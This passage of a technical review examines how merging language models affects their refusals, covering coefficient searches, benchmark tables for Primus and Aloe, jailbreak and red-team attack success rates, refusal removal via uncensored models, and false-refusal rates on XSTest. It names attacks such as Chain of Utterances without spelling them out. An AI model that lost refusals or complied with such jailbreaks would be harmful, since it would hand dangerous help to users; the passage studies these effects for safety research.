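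The team subtracted the chat model, not the pretrained base, from the expert. If the expert was trained from the base, increasing the expert's weight in the merge therefore weakens the chat vector, which does not happen in MergeAlign. Merging two models this way also involves only one difference vector, so TIES only trims and scales it.

### Synthetic refusals and synthetic knowledge

Hammoud and colleagues treat safety as another skill the merged model should retain, so their search for merge coefficients needs safety examples. The procedure needs only a few sample questions as outside data.

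1. Dolphin 2.9, an uncensored model derived from Llama 3, writes harmful questions on 14 topics, such as financial crime, self-harm and hate speech.
2. Each source model answers every question, and Llama Guard 2 picks out the refusals. The program keeps one refusal at random for each question and discards any question that no model refused.
3. The domain expert writes questions in its field after seeing three examples from the benchmarks' validation sets.
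4. The expert answers its own questions, with no check on whether the answers are right.
5. The program searches for coefficients that make the merged model likely to produce both the recorded refusals and the recorded domain answers.

The main experiments used 1,000 question-answer pairs of each kind. The measure of error is cross-entropy, which is low when the merged model gives a high probability to each token of the recorded answer. The evolutionary version of the search tries to maximise

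score = −(error on refusals) − α·(error on domain answers)

with α set to 0.3, so the refusals carry more than three times the weight of the domain answers.

The source models generated these answers without random sampling, so each token is the one to which the source model gave the highest probability. The expert therefore has a low error on the domain set whether or not its answers are correct. A search on domain data alone favors merges that resemble the expert, and OpenBioLLM gives unsafe answers to about half of the harmful prompts.

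The safety data also resemble the safety test. The 14 topics are the BeaverTails harm categories, and Llama Guard 2 both selects the refusals and grades the finished models. The gains could be smaller on other kinds of prompts or with a different classifier.

### How EvoMM and LM-Cocktail choose coefficients

*Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, introduced the method that Hammoud and colleagues call EvoMM. The method draws a random batch of candidates, each a set of merge settings, then builds and scores a merged model for each one. It draws the next batch from values near the best candidates, and repeats. It chooses candidates with CMA-ES, a standard evolutionary algorithm, and uses a batch size of 4 + ⌊3·ln n⌋ for n settings, which gives eight candidates for four settings.

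Sakana AI first used the method to combine a Japanese model with two mathematics models. It ran 1,000 trials, scoring each for accuracy on 1,069 translated school problems but not for safety, and tested the best merge on 250 separate problems. The merged model solved 52.0 per cent of them, compared with 30.0 per cent for the best source model and 35.2 per cent for DARE-TIES with settings from a well-known learning resource on merging. Its weights for the three models added up to nearly 2, so it applied stronger changes than an average would.

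For the safety-aware version, Hammoud and colleagues ran 100 steps, which took about 45 minutes per merge on four A100 GPUs. The search also tuned each merge rule's settings, such as the density in TIES.

LM-Cocktail is a much cheaper method from Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LM-Cocktail*. It measures each source model's error L on a few examples and converts the errors into weights with a softmax:

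weight of model i = exp(−Lᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(−Lⱼ/τ)

The temperature τ controls how sharply the weights favour the model with the lowest error. With τ = 1 and errors of 1.0 and 1.5, the two models get weights of 0.62 and 0.38. Xiao and colleagues found five examples sufficient. When they merged a fine-tuned model with the model it came from, they gave each half the weight instead of using the formula, because the fine-tuned model's error is usually far lower. In one test they fine-tuned Llama 2 chat to classify news articles, which lowered its average score on 29 other tasks from 46.80 to 38.58. The equally weighted merge averaged 47.73 on those tasks and still classified 94.46 per cent of the articles correctly.

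Hammoud and colleagues apply the softmax to both models in a pair, using the refusals and domain answers together as examples. The calculation never tests a merged model, so it can't detect changes that interfere with each other. The weights also must sum to one, which rules out the stronger combinations that worked for Sakana AI and MergeAlign.

### Results for the two pairs

The table gives the safe-response rate and domain accuracy, both in per cent. "Both" means that the search used refusals and domain answers.

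| Model or merge | Search data | Llama pair: safety | Llama pair: biology | Mistral pair: safety | Mistral pair: STEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | | 97.9 | 68.9 | 91.5 | 49.6 |
| Expert | | 48.3 | 71.8 | 64.8 | 53.1 |
| TIES, grid search | None | 89.3 | 74.1 | 72.7 | 53.7 |
| TIES, EvoMM | Domain | 79.8 | 73.2 | 61.6 | 52.0 |
| TIES, EvoMM | Both | 96.0 | 73.6 | 78.1 | 54.2 |
| DARE-TIES, grid search | None | 89.3 | 74.1 | 72.9 | 53.3 |
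| DARE-TIES, EvoMM | Domain | 80.1 | 73.8 | 60.6 | 51.7 |
| DARE-TIES, EvoMM | Both | 96.1 | 73.8 | 78.3 | 54.0 |
| SLERP, grid search | None | 82.3 | 74.1 | 75.1 | 53.7 |
| SLERP, EvoMM | Domain | 86.0 | 74.2 | 71.9 | 52.9 |
| SLERP, EvoMM | Both | 90.7 | 74.2 | 77.6 | 54.0 |
| LM-Cocktail | Domain | 92.6 | 74.1 | 72.5 | 53.3 |
| LM-Cocktail | Both | 94.1 | 74.0 | 74.4 | 53.2 |

Under TIES, the medical merge from the grid search gave about 185 unsafe answers to the 1,733 prompts. Searching on domain data alone raised this to about 350, while adding refusals to the search lowered it to about 69, compared with about 36 for the chat model, Llama. The safety-aware merge was only half a point less accurate on biology than the grid-search merge and still scored higher than both of its source models.

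The Mistral pair did much worse. Its safest merge gave safe responses 78.3 per cent of the time, compared with 91.5 per cent for Mistral-Instruct alone. When the search used only domain data, TIES and DARE-TIES produced merges less safe than MAmmoTH2, the less safe of the two source models.

Searching on domain data alone was meant only to improve domain skill, yet it also gave lower accuracy than the grid search under TIES and DARE-TIES in both pairs. But the grid search selected for accuracy, while EvoMM selected for similarity to the expert's answers, which may be wrong.

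For the medical pair, TIES and DARE-TIES have identical grid-search scores. That would happen if the best density were 1 for both, because TIES then trims nothing and DARE drops nothing. Both would reduce to the same weighted average of Llama and OpenBioLLM.

### How much safety the selection rule cost

For every method, Hammoud and colleagues chose the merge with the highest domain accuracy, ignoring safety. For TIES and DARE-TIES, they searched a grid of nine settings, with weights and densities of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. At a weight and density of 1, the merged model is the expert itself. For SLERP, they searched ten weights from 0.1 to 1. They published only the chosen result from each grid, so the scores don't show how safe a slightly less accurate merge would have been. They then compared these results with a search that included safety in its objective.

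Accuracy was a poor guide to safety in the medical pair. LM-Cocktail is a linear merge and SLERP is nearly one, so their five medical merges lie close to a single line between Llama and OpenBioLLM. Their biology scores range only from 74.0 to 74.2, but their safe-response rates are 82.3, 86.0, 90.7, 92.6 and 94.1 per cent. The SLERP grid should contain settings close to those the other searches found, so using safety to choose between merges of nearly equal accuracy would probably have raised the grid search's safe-response rate well above 82.3 per cent. Much of the reported safety loss in this pair therefore seems to come from the choice of coefficient rather than from an unavoidable conflict between the models.

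That explanation does not work for the Mistral pair, where the more accurate merges also tended to be safer. The three merges with the highest STEM scores had safe-response rates of 77.6 to 78.3 per cent, and the two with the lowest STEM scores were the least safe. Even the safest of these merges was 13 points below Mistral-Instruct. Merges closer to Mistral-Instruct would presumably have been safer but weaker in STEM subjects, but the team did not publish results for such merges or the coefficients it found.

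A more informative report would list the Pareto set, which contains every merge that no other merge beats on both scores. *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization for Model Merging* (2026) describes a search for such sets with models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 families. Its objectives are instruction following, mathematics and code, but a developer could add a safe-response rate.

### Changing the search

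Hammoud and colleagues varied one part of the search at a time, using TIES on the medical pair. The standard version used synthetic data, α = 0.3, 1,000 pairs of each kind and 100 steps.

| Search | Safety | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.0 | 73.6 |
| α = 1 | 88.9 | 73.4 |
| Real questions | 96.2 | 73.8 |
| 200 pairs of each kind | 95.6 | 73.7 |
| 500 pairs of each kind | 93.0 | 73.8 |
| 50 steps | 95.7 | 73.2 |
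| 200 steps | 97.3 | 72.2 |
| 300 steps | 96.3 | 72.8 |
| Domain data only, synthetic | 79.8 | 73.2 |
| Domain data only, real questions | 89.7 | 73.8 |

The real questions came from the validation sets of the biology benchmarks and from the BeaverTails training set, although the source models still wrote the answers. Using real questions made little difference to the safety-aware search, but it raised the safe-response rate of the domain-only search by 9.9 points, to about the level of the grid search. The low score of 79.8 was therefore due in large part to the synthetic questions and overstates the risk of searching on domain data in general.

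Setting α to 1, which weights refusals and domain answers equally, lowered safety by seven points and did not improve accuracy. The team reports that accuracy stayed competitive even at α = 0, when the search ignored domain answers, so the synthetic domain answers evidently contributed little in this pair. The team chose α = 0.3 because it gave the highest accuracy, but does not say whether it measured this on questions outside the final test.

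Using more data did not steadily improve safety. The safe-response rate fell from 95.6 to 93.0 per cent between 200 and 500 pairs and then rose to 96.0. The dip probably occurred because search results vary by a few points with the data sample and the random candidates. Variation in grading is a less likely cause, since the paper's three scores for Mistral-Instruct differ by at most 0.4 points. The paper gives only one result for each setting, so small differences between the merge rules are weak evidence that one rule is better.

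Hammoud and colleagues suggest that accuracy drops at 200 steps because refusals are harder to transfer and need more steps. But the objective also weights refusals more heavily, so a longer search may simply give up more biology accuracy for safety. The partial reversal at 300 steps is a reason to be cautious about both explanations.

### Merges of three and seven models

The team then added WizardMath-7B, a mathematics model, to Mistral-Instruct and MAmmoTH2, and tested the merged models on ARC (science questions) and WinoGrande (common-sense reasoning).

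| Model or merge | Search data | Safety | ARC | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Instruct | | 91.6 | 54.4 | 73.5 |
| WizardMath | | 80.0 | 51.3 | 74.2 |
| MAmmoTH2 | | 65.0 | 57.2 | 70.6 |
| TIES, grid search | None | 76.5 | 59.2 | 74.8 |
| TIES, EvoMM | Domain | 49.1 | 56.2 | 73.2 |
| TIES, EvoMM | Both | 76.6 | 59.6 | 75.2 |
| DARE-TIES, grid search | None | 72.8 | 59.4 | 74.6 |
| DARE-TIES, EvoMM | Domain | 48.3 | 57.0 | 74.0 |
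| DARE-TIES, EvoMM | Both | 81.1 | 59.6 | 73.7 |
| LM-Cocktail | Domain | 62.3 | 58.0 | 73.6 |
| LM-Cocktail | Both | 65.3 | 58.3 | 74.1 |

With TIES, adding refusals to the search only brought the safe-response rate back to the level of the grid search. DARE-TIES improved on its grid result by eight points but lost 0.9 points on WinoGrande. All three merges that used only domain data were less safe than MAmmoTH2, the least safe source model, two of them by about 16 points. This is possibly because each source model's refusals depend on its own weight changes, and merging weakens all of those changes. Huang and colleagues saw a similar effect when they added half a chat vector to Chinese-LLaMA.

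A public merge of seven Mistral-based models, mistral-megamerge-dare-7b, shows the same problem outside the experiment. Users had downloaded it more than 3,000 times by June 2024. Hammoud and colleagues measured a safe-response rate of 53.0 per cent for the merge, compared with 61.8 to 93.0 per cent for its source models. They did not choose the merge's settings, so their selection rule can't explain the low score. They also found that the merge did not consistently outperform its sources, so it became less safe without a clear gain in skill.

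These merges are a reason not to assume that a merged model will be at least as safe as its least safe source. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) describes merges between a base model and its instruction-tuned version as inherently at least as safe as the base model. In its tests on Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B, scores on ToxiGen, a toxicity test, fell as the base model's share grew and levelled off near the base model's own score. These results support the assumption for those two models but do not guarantee it for other merges, especially those that include a separately trained expert.

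### One aligned parent and a shared template

The method needs at least one source model that refuses reliably, since the source models supply the refusals. Hammoud and colleagues recommend testing every source model before merging. The safety-aware merges came close to Llama's high score but stayed well below Mistral's lower one, so a weaker chat model may also lose more of its safety in a merge. There were only two pairs, so other differences between the models could explain this.

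*Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* reports that the chat model was Mistral-Instruct version 0.2, while the math expert, WizardMath, descends from version 0.1 of the Mistral base model. If Mistral AI changed the pretrained weights between versions, subtracting the chat model from the expert would also capture changes unrelated to chat or mathematics.

As in other merges, the source models must also share an architecture and a chat template. Here the template affects the search as well as the finished model. If the expert was trained with a different template, the search will measure the expert's error on text in an unfamiliar format and may choose the wrong coefficients.

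### Later tests and criticism

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) ran the closest later test in *When Skills Meet Safety*. They made 120 merges from three chat models (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct version 0.3). Each merge added either a mathematics skill or the changes from an uncensored model, using one of four merge rules and one of five coefficients from 0.2 to 1. They tested the merges on 400 harmful prompts and counted an answer as unsafe only if two classifiers both labelled it unsafe.

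Before merging, the unsafe rates were 20 per cent for Qwen, 17 for Llama and 48 for Mistral. Adding the uncensored model raised the rates steadily as the coefficient grew, to 61 per cent for Qwen and 54 for Llama. Adding the mathematics skill lowered both models' rates, but Ma and colleagues attribute most of the apparent drop to errors in grading answers about copyrighted text. With Mistral, both additions raised the unsafe rate, to between 51 and 65 per cent. An unsafe addition can make a merged model less safe, but so can a harmless one if the chat model's refusals are weak. This fits the poor results of the 2024 Mistral pair, although the versions and experts differ.

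The four merge rules gave unsafe rates within 3.5 points of each other at the same coefficient, so the larger gaps between rules in the 2024 grid searches may reflect the coefficients that the team selected. A result from Qwen also supports the criticism of selecting coefficients by accuracy. Adding the uncensored model's changes at 0.6 instead of 0.2 raised the unsafe rate from 26 to 46 per cent, but the merged model still solved 80 per cent of the GSM8K problems. The uncensored model was not a mathematics expert, so this is a simpler case than OpenBioLLM.

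Ma and colleagues also criticise the 2024 study for testing safety only with fixed prompts. They found that a low rate of unsafe responses to such prompts did not predict resistance to attacks that adapt to the model. They further object that the remedy requires synthetic safety data and a new search for every merge.

*LED-Merging* (2025), which uses gradients to decide which neurons to take from each model, reports a case in which merging with an unsafe expert produced a model that was safer than the aligned model on the HarmBench safety test. The merged model gave harmful answers to 14.75 per cent of the prompts, compared with 61.25 per cent for the code expert, which was based on Llama 3 8B, and 21.50 per cent for the aligned model. In mathematics, the same method lost much of the expert's ability. The merged model solved 52.39 per cent of GSM8K, compared with 79.00 per cent for the expert.

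Multiple-choice scores and safe-response rates would not reveal damaged writing. *The Pitfalls of Text Degeneration When Aligning LLMs Through Model Merge* reports that merged models can produce stretches of degenerate text even when their overall performance appears to improve. *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (2026) observes that studies like the 2024 one treat safety only as something to preserve or recover, and it tests whether a merge can balance two different fine-tuned behaviours. A test of false refusals would have shown whether the safety-aware search achieved its 96 per cent partly by refusing harmless medical questions.

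Ma and colleagues propose SubSafe-Merge as an alternative to searching that uses no harmful data. They take the difference in weights between the chat model and a version with its refusals removed, find the main directions of that difference in each layer, and delete those directions from the expert's weight changes. This lowered Qwen's unsafe rate from 46 to 18 per cent after a merge with an uncensored model made by the same refusal-removal technique. When ordinary fine-tuning had removed the refusals, the rate fell only from 47 to 45 per cent. The weight changes from medicine, finance and law training barely overlapped with the deleted directions, so the method would leave such experts nearly unchanged. It is therefore unlikely to help with a medical expert that is unsafe because it never learned to refuse.

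## Two released models: Primus in cybersecurity and Aloe in healthcare

Some developers use a merge as one step in preparing a specialist model for release. The security company Trend Micro used it as the last step in making Llama-Primus-Merged, its cybersecurity model. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center gave its Aloe healthcare models preference training after the merge, partly to make them refuse harmful requests. Both teams used DARE-TIES and included an official chat model in the merge.

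### From Llama 3.1 to a cybersecurity model

In *PRIMUS*, Yu, Chiang and colleagues (2025) continued pretraining Meta's chat model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on about 2.8 billion tokens. Of these, 191 million came from a hand-picked collection of security news, books, company websites and threat reports. The rest came from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages, which the team filtered with a classifier for security content. They set a low cut-off, so some pages were about other subjects, and they note that general text can help limit forgetting.

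Two passes over this text raised the model's total on seven cybersecurity benchmarks from 2.29 to 2.66. However, although it had started as a chat model, it now tended to continue a prompt instead of following the instruction. The training had evidently weakened its chat behaviour and may also have weakened its refusals.

To restore instruction following, the team fine-tuned the model on 496 security tasks, such as explaining an alert or analysing a suspicious command, and 339 general conversations, all with answers written by GPT-4o. The task list includes no refusals of harmful requests. The fine-tuned model scored 7.91 out of ten on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations graded by GPT-4, compared with 8.35 for the original chat model. The team then merged it with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to close the gap.

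### The search that chose 0.75 to 0.25

Yu, Chiang and colleagues merged the Primus model with the chat model in the ratio (0.5 + w) : (0.5 − w), trying eleven values of w from 0 to 0.5. These ranged from equal shares to the unmerged Primus model, so no candidate gave the chat model more than half. The best ratio was 0.75 for Primus to 0.25 for the chat model.

They chose the ratio that maximised

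score = 0.3 × MT-Bench + 0.7 × cybersecurity total

The cybersecurity total, which does not include safety, is the sum of six benchmark scores, each between 0 and 1, minus the average error in predicting a vulnerability's severity.

| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Primus before the merge | Llama-Primus-Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISSP (security certification questions) | 0.7073 | 0.7132 | 0.7191 |
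| CTI-MCQ (threat intelligence questions) | 0.6420 | 0.6660 | 0.6656 |
| CTI-RCM (causes of vulnerabilities) | 0.5910 | 0.6660 | 0.6620 |
| CTI-ATE (attack techniques in threat descriptions) | 0.2721 | 0.3348 | 0.3387 |
| CyberMetric (general security questions) | 0.8560 | 0.8640 | 0.8660 |
| SecEval (general security questions) | 0.4966 | 0.4943 | 0.5062 |
| CTI-VSP (severity error, lower is better) | 1.2712 | 1.1161 | 1.1233 |
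| **Cybersecurity total** | 2.29 | 2.62 | 2.63 |
| MT-Bench | 8.35 | 7.91 | 8.29 |
| **Selection score** | 4.11 | 4.21 | 4.33 |

Merging recovered most of the chat performance Primus had lost and left its total cybersecurity score almost unchanged. More than 90% of the resulting increase in the selection score came from MT-Bench.

The merged model's cybersecurity total is 14.84 per cent higher than the chat model's, but this figure overstates the improvement. Subtracting the severity error lowers the chat model's total, so the same gain becomes a larger percentage. The average of the other six scores rose by about three percentage points, from 0.594 to 0.626. The smaller severity error accounts for 43 per cent of the gain in the total.

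Primus training began from the chat model, so a weighted average of 0.75 Primus and 0.25 chat model keeps the chat vector at full strength and reduces the Primus changes by a quarter. The coefficient of 0.75 is close to the 0.7 that worked best when Ueda and colleagues merged a finance expert model with its base.

DARE-TIES only approximates this average because of its random drops and sign election. The random drops would affect both the chat vector and the Primus changes if the team subtracted the pretrained Llama 3.1 from both models, but only the Primus changes if they subtracted the chat model. The paper specifies neither the subtracted model nor the density, so readers cannot tell how close the merge is to the simple average.

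The Primus team published results only for the merge ratio they selected. Among Hammoud and colleagues' medical merges, safety varied widely even when accuracy was nearly equal, so another Primus ratio with a similar selection score may have been safer. A larger successor, described in the model card for *Llama-Primus-Nemotron-70B-Base*, follows the same steps but uses DELLA, a method related to DARE, to merge with its original chat model.

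### Safety scores with no stated direction

Yu, Chiang and colleagues tested the merged model with Garak, an open-source program that sends a model many kinds of attack. They report no significant differences from Llama 3.1. Trend Micro's model card, *Primus*, gives the same Garak scores and adds a result from XSTest, which tests whether a model refuses harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

| Test | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (%) | Llama-Primus-Merged (%) |
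|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks ("dan") | 28.98 | 41.70 |
| Encoded prompts | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Hallucination and injection ("goodside") | 77.08 | 72.10 |
| Hidden instructions | 75.55 | 74.00 |
| Copyrighted text | 95.71 | 96.90 |
| Malware generation | 14.34 | 29.00 |
| Toxicity prompts | 90.03 | 85.40 |
| Hallucination ("snowball") | 59.67 | 84.20 |
| Cross-site scripting | 100.00 | 98.30 |
| XSTest ("over refuse") | 93.20 | 83.20 |

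Neither the paper nor the card explains whether a high percentage is good or bad, but the scores seem more likely to be pass rates than failure rates. If they were failure rates, Llama 3.1 would have failed 90 per cent of the toxicity tests and refused 93 per cent of harmless XSTest prompts, which is hard to believe of a widely used chat model.

If the scores are read as pass rates, the merged model resisted more jailbreaks than Llama 3.1 and passed twice as many malware tests, though it still failed 71 per cent of them. It also refused more harmless prompts, with false refusals rising from 6.8 to 16.8 per cent. These results are consistent with the model refusing more often in general. False refusals are a practical problem in cybersecurity, where ordinary requests often mention malware or attacks.

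On the opposite reading, the merged model was twice as likely to fail a malware test, which would be a serious fault in a cybersecurity model. Either way, the malware score doubled, so the claim of no significant differences needs more explanation than the paper gives. The paper and card do not report how many prompts each test used, and readers would need that number to judge the smaller changes.

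The team warns that Primus has no mechanism for handling harmful, biased or toxic content and recommends it only for research. They did not publish Garak or XSTest scores for the model before the merge, so the changes could come from the security pretraining, the 835 examples or the merge.

They also trained the merged model further on 2,402 correct solutions that OpenAI's o1-preview gave to security problems, producing Llama-Primus-Reasoning. The extra training raised the CISSP score from 76.03 to 77.80 per cent when both models reasoned before answering. The team reports no safety test of the reasoning model, so the merged model's safety scores may not apply to it.

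### Aloe's merge before preference training

In *Aloe*, Gururajan, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2024) built the first Aloe models by fine-tuning two base models, Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B, on about 500 million tokens, mostly medical questions and answers, with some general instructions. They did no continual pretraining because they expected little benefit from it when base models had already been trained on so much text.

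They then used DARE-TIES to merge each fine-tuned model with two chat models. The Llama version combined three checkpoints:

- Llama3-Aloe-8B-v1, their fine-tuned medical model
- Llama 3 8B Instruct, Meta's official chat model
- llama-3-neural-chat-v1-8b, another instruction-tuned model

The Mistral version combined the fine-tuned model with Starling-LM-7B-Beta and WizardLM-2. The team picked these models because they were the best-performing instruction-tuned versions of each base model at the time. The team continued with the Llama merge because its medical accuracy was higher.

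The table gives accuracy on medical questions, in per cent. CareQA is a newer set of questions from official healthcare exams.

| Model | MedMCQA | MedQA | PubMedQA | MMLU medical | CareQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 56.83 | 60.49 | 74.60 | 71.58 | 67.56 | 68.89 |
| Aloe after fine-tuning | 55.82 | 58.91 | 74.40 | 66.94 | 60.77 | 65.16 |
| Aloe after merging | 58.88 | 62.37 | 77.00 | 72.55 | 67.74 | 70.31 |
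| Aloe after preference training | 59.05 | 62.29 | 77.20 | 72.74 | 67.56 | 70.25 |

Merging gave by far the largest gain after fine-tuning, at 5.15 points. Much of that gain made up for the fine-tuned model's 3.73-point deficit against Meta's chat model, and the merged model finished 1.42 points above the chat model. In the Mistral version, merging raised the average by only 0.37 points, from 66.35 to 66.72, so much of the large gain with Llama probably came from the strong chat model used in the merge.

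Preference training left medical accuracy almost unchanged. Whatever it did for safety, it cost the model little on these questions.

### Red teaming after the merge

Gururajan and colleagues applied DPO to the merged model in two stages. The first used about 11,000 publicly available preference pairs. For the second, they collected 1,675 adversarial prompts covering several attack styles and set 477 aside for testing. Aloe answered the remaining 1,198, and Llama Guard 2 flagged the unsafe answers. The team paired these with refusals from GPT-4 Turbo as the preferred answers. They mixed in HelpSteer, a helpfulness dataset, to balance refusals with ordinary replies.

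The team measured the attack success rate, the share of adversarial prompts that produce an unsafe answer. It fell from 56 to 52 per cent, or about 19 fewer unsafe answers across the 477 test prompts. The paper describes these figures as before and after DPO, but the 56 per cent was measured after the first DPO stage. They did not report a rate for the merged model before any preference training.

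More than half of the attacks still worked after both stages, and the real share was probably higher. In a check of 200 answers, a human reviewer disagreed with Llama Guard 2 on 41, including about 38 that the classifier had marked safe but the reviewer considered harmful. If the classifier made errors at the same rate on the test set, a rough estimate of the final attack success rate would be 70 per cent.

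The Aloe team also compared the finished model with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on other measures. Aloe did better on tests of ethics and common misconceptions but gave more toxic output, with a ToxiGen score of 10.68 compared with 8.20. It was also more biased and more likely to change its answers to suit the user. The team thinks Meta probably used far more preference data for its chat model. They did not report that model's attack success rate on the same 477 prompts, so it is unclear whether Aloe was more or less resistant to attacks than the official model it was merged with.

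Gururajan and colleagues released only the version trained with DPO, citing responsibility. They evidently did not consider the merged checkpoint safe enough to publish without further training.

### Four larger recipes in 2025

Garcia-Gasulla, Bayarri-Planas and colleagues (2025), in *The Aloe Family Recipe for Open and Specialized Healthcare LLMs*, kept the same order for four new models, called Aloe Beta. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 base models on about two million examples, a fifth of them general, then merged each result with the official chat model from the same family. They considered several merge rules, including linear and TIES, and chose DARE-TIES based on their own benchmarks and earlier work. They wanted to combine their model's medical knowledge with the chat model's general ability to follow instructions, and they do not mention refusals as a purpose of the merge.

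The preference training was much larger than in 2024. The first DPO stage used 251,956 examples, but only 6,759 came from safety datasets, and the rest covered medical answers and general preferences. The second stage used 24,143 adversarial examples, including many jailbreaks. HPAI's model card, *Llama3.1 Aloe Beta 8B*, describes stronger alignment and safety stages as an improvement over the 2024 version.

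The team tested safety with S-Eval, a benchmark with ten styles of attack, and used Llama Guard 3 to judge the answers. The table compares each finished Aloe model with the official chat model used in its merge.

| Aloe Beta model | Medical accuracy: chat model | Medical accuracy: Aloe | Attack success: chat model (%) | Attack success: Aloe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B (Qwen2.5) | 66.96 | 70.38 | 29 | 27 |
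| 8B (Llama 3.1) | 67.15 | 67.87 | 17 | 22 |
| 70B (Llama 3.1) | 80.76 | 80.88 | 15 | 7 |
| 72B (Qwen2.5) | 80.34 | 82.54 | 14 | 8 |

The Aloe models based on Qwen gained two to three and a half points in medical accuracy over the corresponding chat models, while those based on Llama gained less than one. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues suggest that Meta's instruction tuning was especially thorough and may have included medical data. They also asked 49 healthcare experts to choose between answers from the two largest Aloe models and the corresponding chat models. In 695 choices, the experts showed no statistically significant preference between the models in any pair.

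The safety results depended strongly on model size. Attack success fell by about half in the two largest models and by only two points in the 7B model, and it rose by five points in the 8B model. The 8B model was especially vulnerable to an attack called Chain of Utterances, which succeeded 63 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent for its chat partner. The attack never worked on the 70B Aloe model but worked 21 per cent of the time on that model's chat partner. Merging and preference training in the same order therefore does not guarantee a model as safe as its chat partner.

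Other studies have found that Llama Guard 3 misses many harmful answers, so all the true rates are probably higher. The S-Eval comparison also leaves out false refusals.

### Whether the merge supplied the refusals

Primus started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was already able to refuse requests. The merge moved the weights partway back towards that model, and no later step trained Llama-Primus-Merged to refuse. If the security training had weakened refusals, reducing its changes to the weights by a quarter could have partly restored them, but the team did not measure whether refusals had weakened. Garak scores for the model after pretraining and after fine-tuning would show this, and scores at several merge ratios would show whether 0.75 was a good choice for safety.

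Aloe's developers fine-tuned base models, so the official chat vector first entered through the merge. It could have brought refusals, as it did in MergeAlign, but the developers relied on training after the merge for safety. In 2024 they trained the model on refusals paired with its own unsafe answers, and in 2025 they added a separate stage against jailbreaks. The 2024 refusal training lowered attack success by only four points, so it was at most a partial source of the finished model's refusals.

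The 70B and 72B models provide better evidence that later training helped. Both were safer than the chat models merged into them, while a merge that kept all of a chat model's refusals would be expected only to match that model's safety. Merging alone could still explain the result, since *LED-Merging* reports a merge that was safer than its aligned parent. The 8B result could mean that the merge lost refusals and DPO failed to restore them, or that the merge kept them and DPO weakened them, as happened when the MergeAlign team trained their finance expert.

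Neither Aloe paper reports attack success both after fine-tuning and after merging. Without both figures, readers cannot separate the effect of the merge from that of the preference training, and developers cannot tell whether a similar model needs DPO. Running the same adversarial prompts on the chat model and the fine-tuned, merged and final checkpoints would answer both questions.

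## Merging a domain fine-tune back into the chat model it came from

Trend Micro merged Primus with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the chat model it was trained from, but published no safety scores for the unmerged Primus. Other groups have studied this kind of merge on smaller fine-tunes and measured safety before and after. They take a chat model that refuses harmful requests and fine-tune it on harmless task data, which often weakens its refusals. They then try to restore the refusals without repeating the chat training.

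If c is the chat vector and e is the change from task training, linearly merging a fine-tune with the chat model it came from gives base + c + λ·e, so only the task changes shrink, as with Primus.

### Interpolating between the chat model and its fine-tune

Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, tested this merge in a study that they first released in December 2024 and later revised. Their formula is

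merged model = (1 − λ)·chat model + λ·fine-tuned model

They trained low-rank adapters, so the merge amounts to multiplying each adapter by λ before adding it to the chat model. The main experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-It, a small chat model from Google. Each learned four tasks separately:

- reasoning, with worked solutions as training data and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, as the test
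- medical assistance, with real conversations between patients and doctors
- programming, tested by the share of HumanEval problems solved within ten attempts
- tool use, which means writing correct calls to software functions

For medicine and tool use, the score is the similarity between the model's answer and a reference answer. The team trained every model three times with different random seeds and averaged the results. They stopped training after 500 steps (200 for tool use) because longer training gave weaker models. With eight examples per step, 500 steps cover about 4,000 examples.

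They measured safety with 520 harmful instructions from AdvBench and 330 from HEx-PHI, which covers 11 categories such as malware and fraud. WildGuard, an open classifier, labelled the answers. They tried nine values of λ, from 0.1 to 0.9, and chose the one with the best task score on validation data. They plot results for all nine values but give numbers only for the chosen one, without stating which it is. The table shows those numbers for the linear merge, with similarity scores multiplied by 100.

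| Task and model | Task: chat model | Task: fine-tuned | Task: merged | AdvBench unsafe (%): fine-tuned | AdvBench unsafe (%): merged | HEx-PHI unsafe (%): fine-tuned | HEx-PHI unsafe (%): merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, Llama | 61.30 | 67.84 | 69.23 | 4.25 | 0.64 | 12.41 | 6.38 |
| Reasoning, Gemma | 28.98 | 39.16 | 40.07 | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| Reasoning, Qwen | 24.16 | 65.94 | 66.96 | 2.44 | 1.03 | 17.88 | 12.32 |
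| Medicine, Llama | 52.42 | 57.11 | 57.38 | 30.06 | 0.32 | 38.85 | 4.06 |
| Medicine, Gemma | 51.51 | 52.54 | 52.43 | 1.41 | 1.15 | 1.92 | 1.21 |
| Medicine, Qwen | 52.71 | 57.51 | 57.21 | 0.77 | 0.45 | 12.42 | 11.11 |
| Programming, Llama | 71.63 | 74.19 | 75.32 | 2.25 | 0.71 | 11.67 | 4.27 |
| Programming, Gemma | 51.96 | 52.63 | 53.04 | 2.76 | 1.73 | 5.76 | 3.03 |
| Programming, Qwen | 85.89 | 88.06 | 89.37 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 7.98 | 7.88 |
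| Tool use, Llama | 89.79 | 89.89 | 92.66 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 3.45 | 2.44 |
| Tool use, Gemma | 72.80 | 88.02 | 87.93 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Tool use, Qwen | 93.57 | 93.69 | 94.89 | 0.58 | 0.13 | 8.08 | 9.39 |

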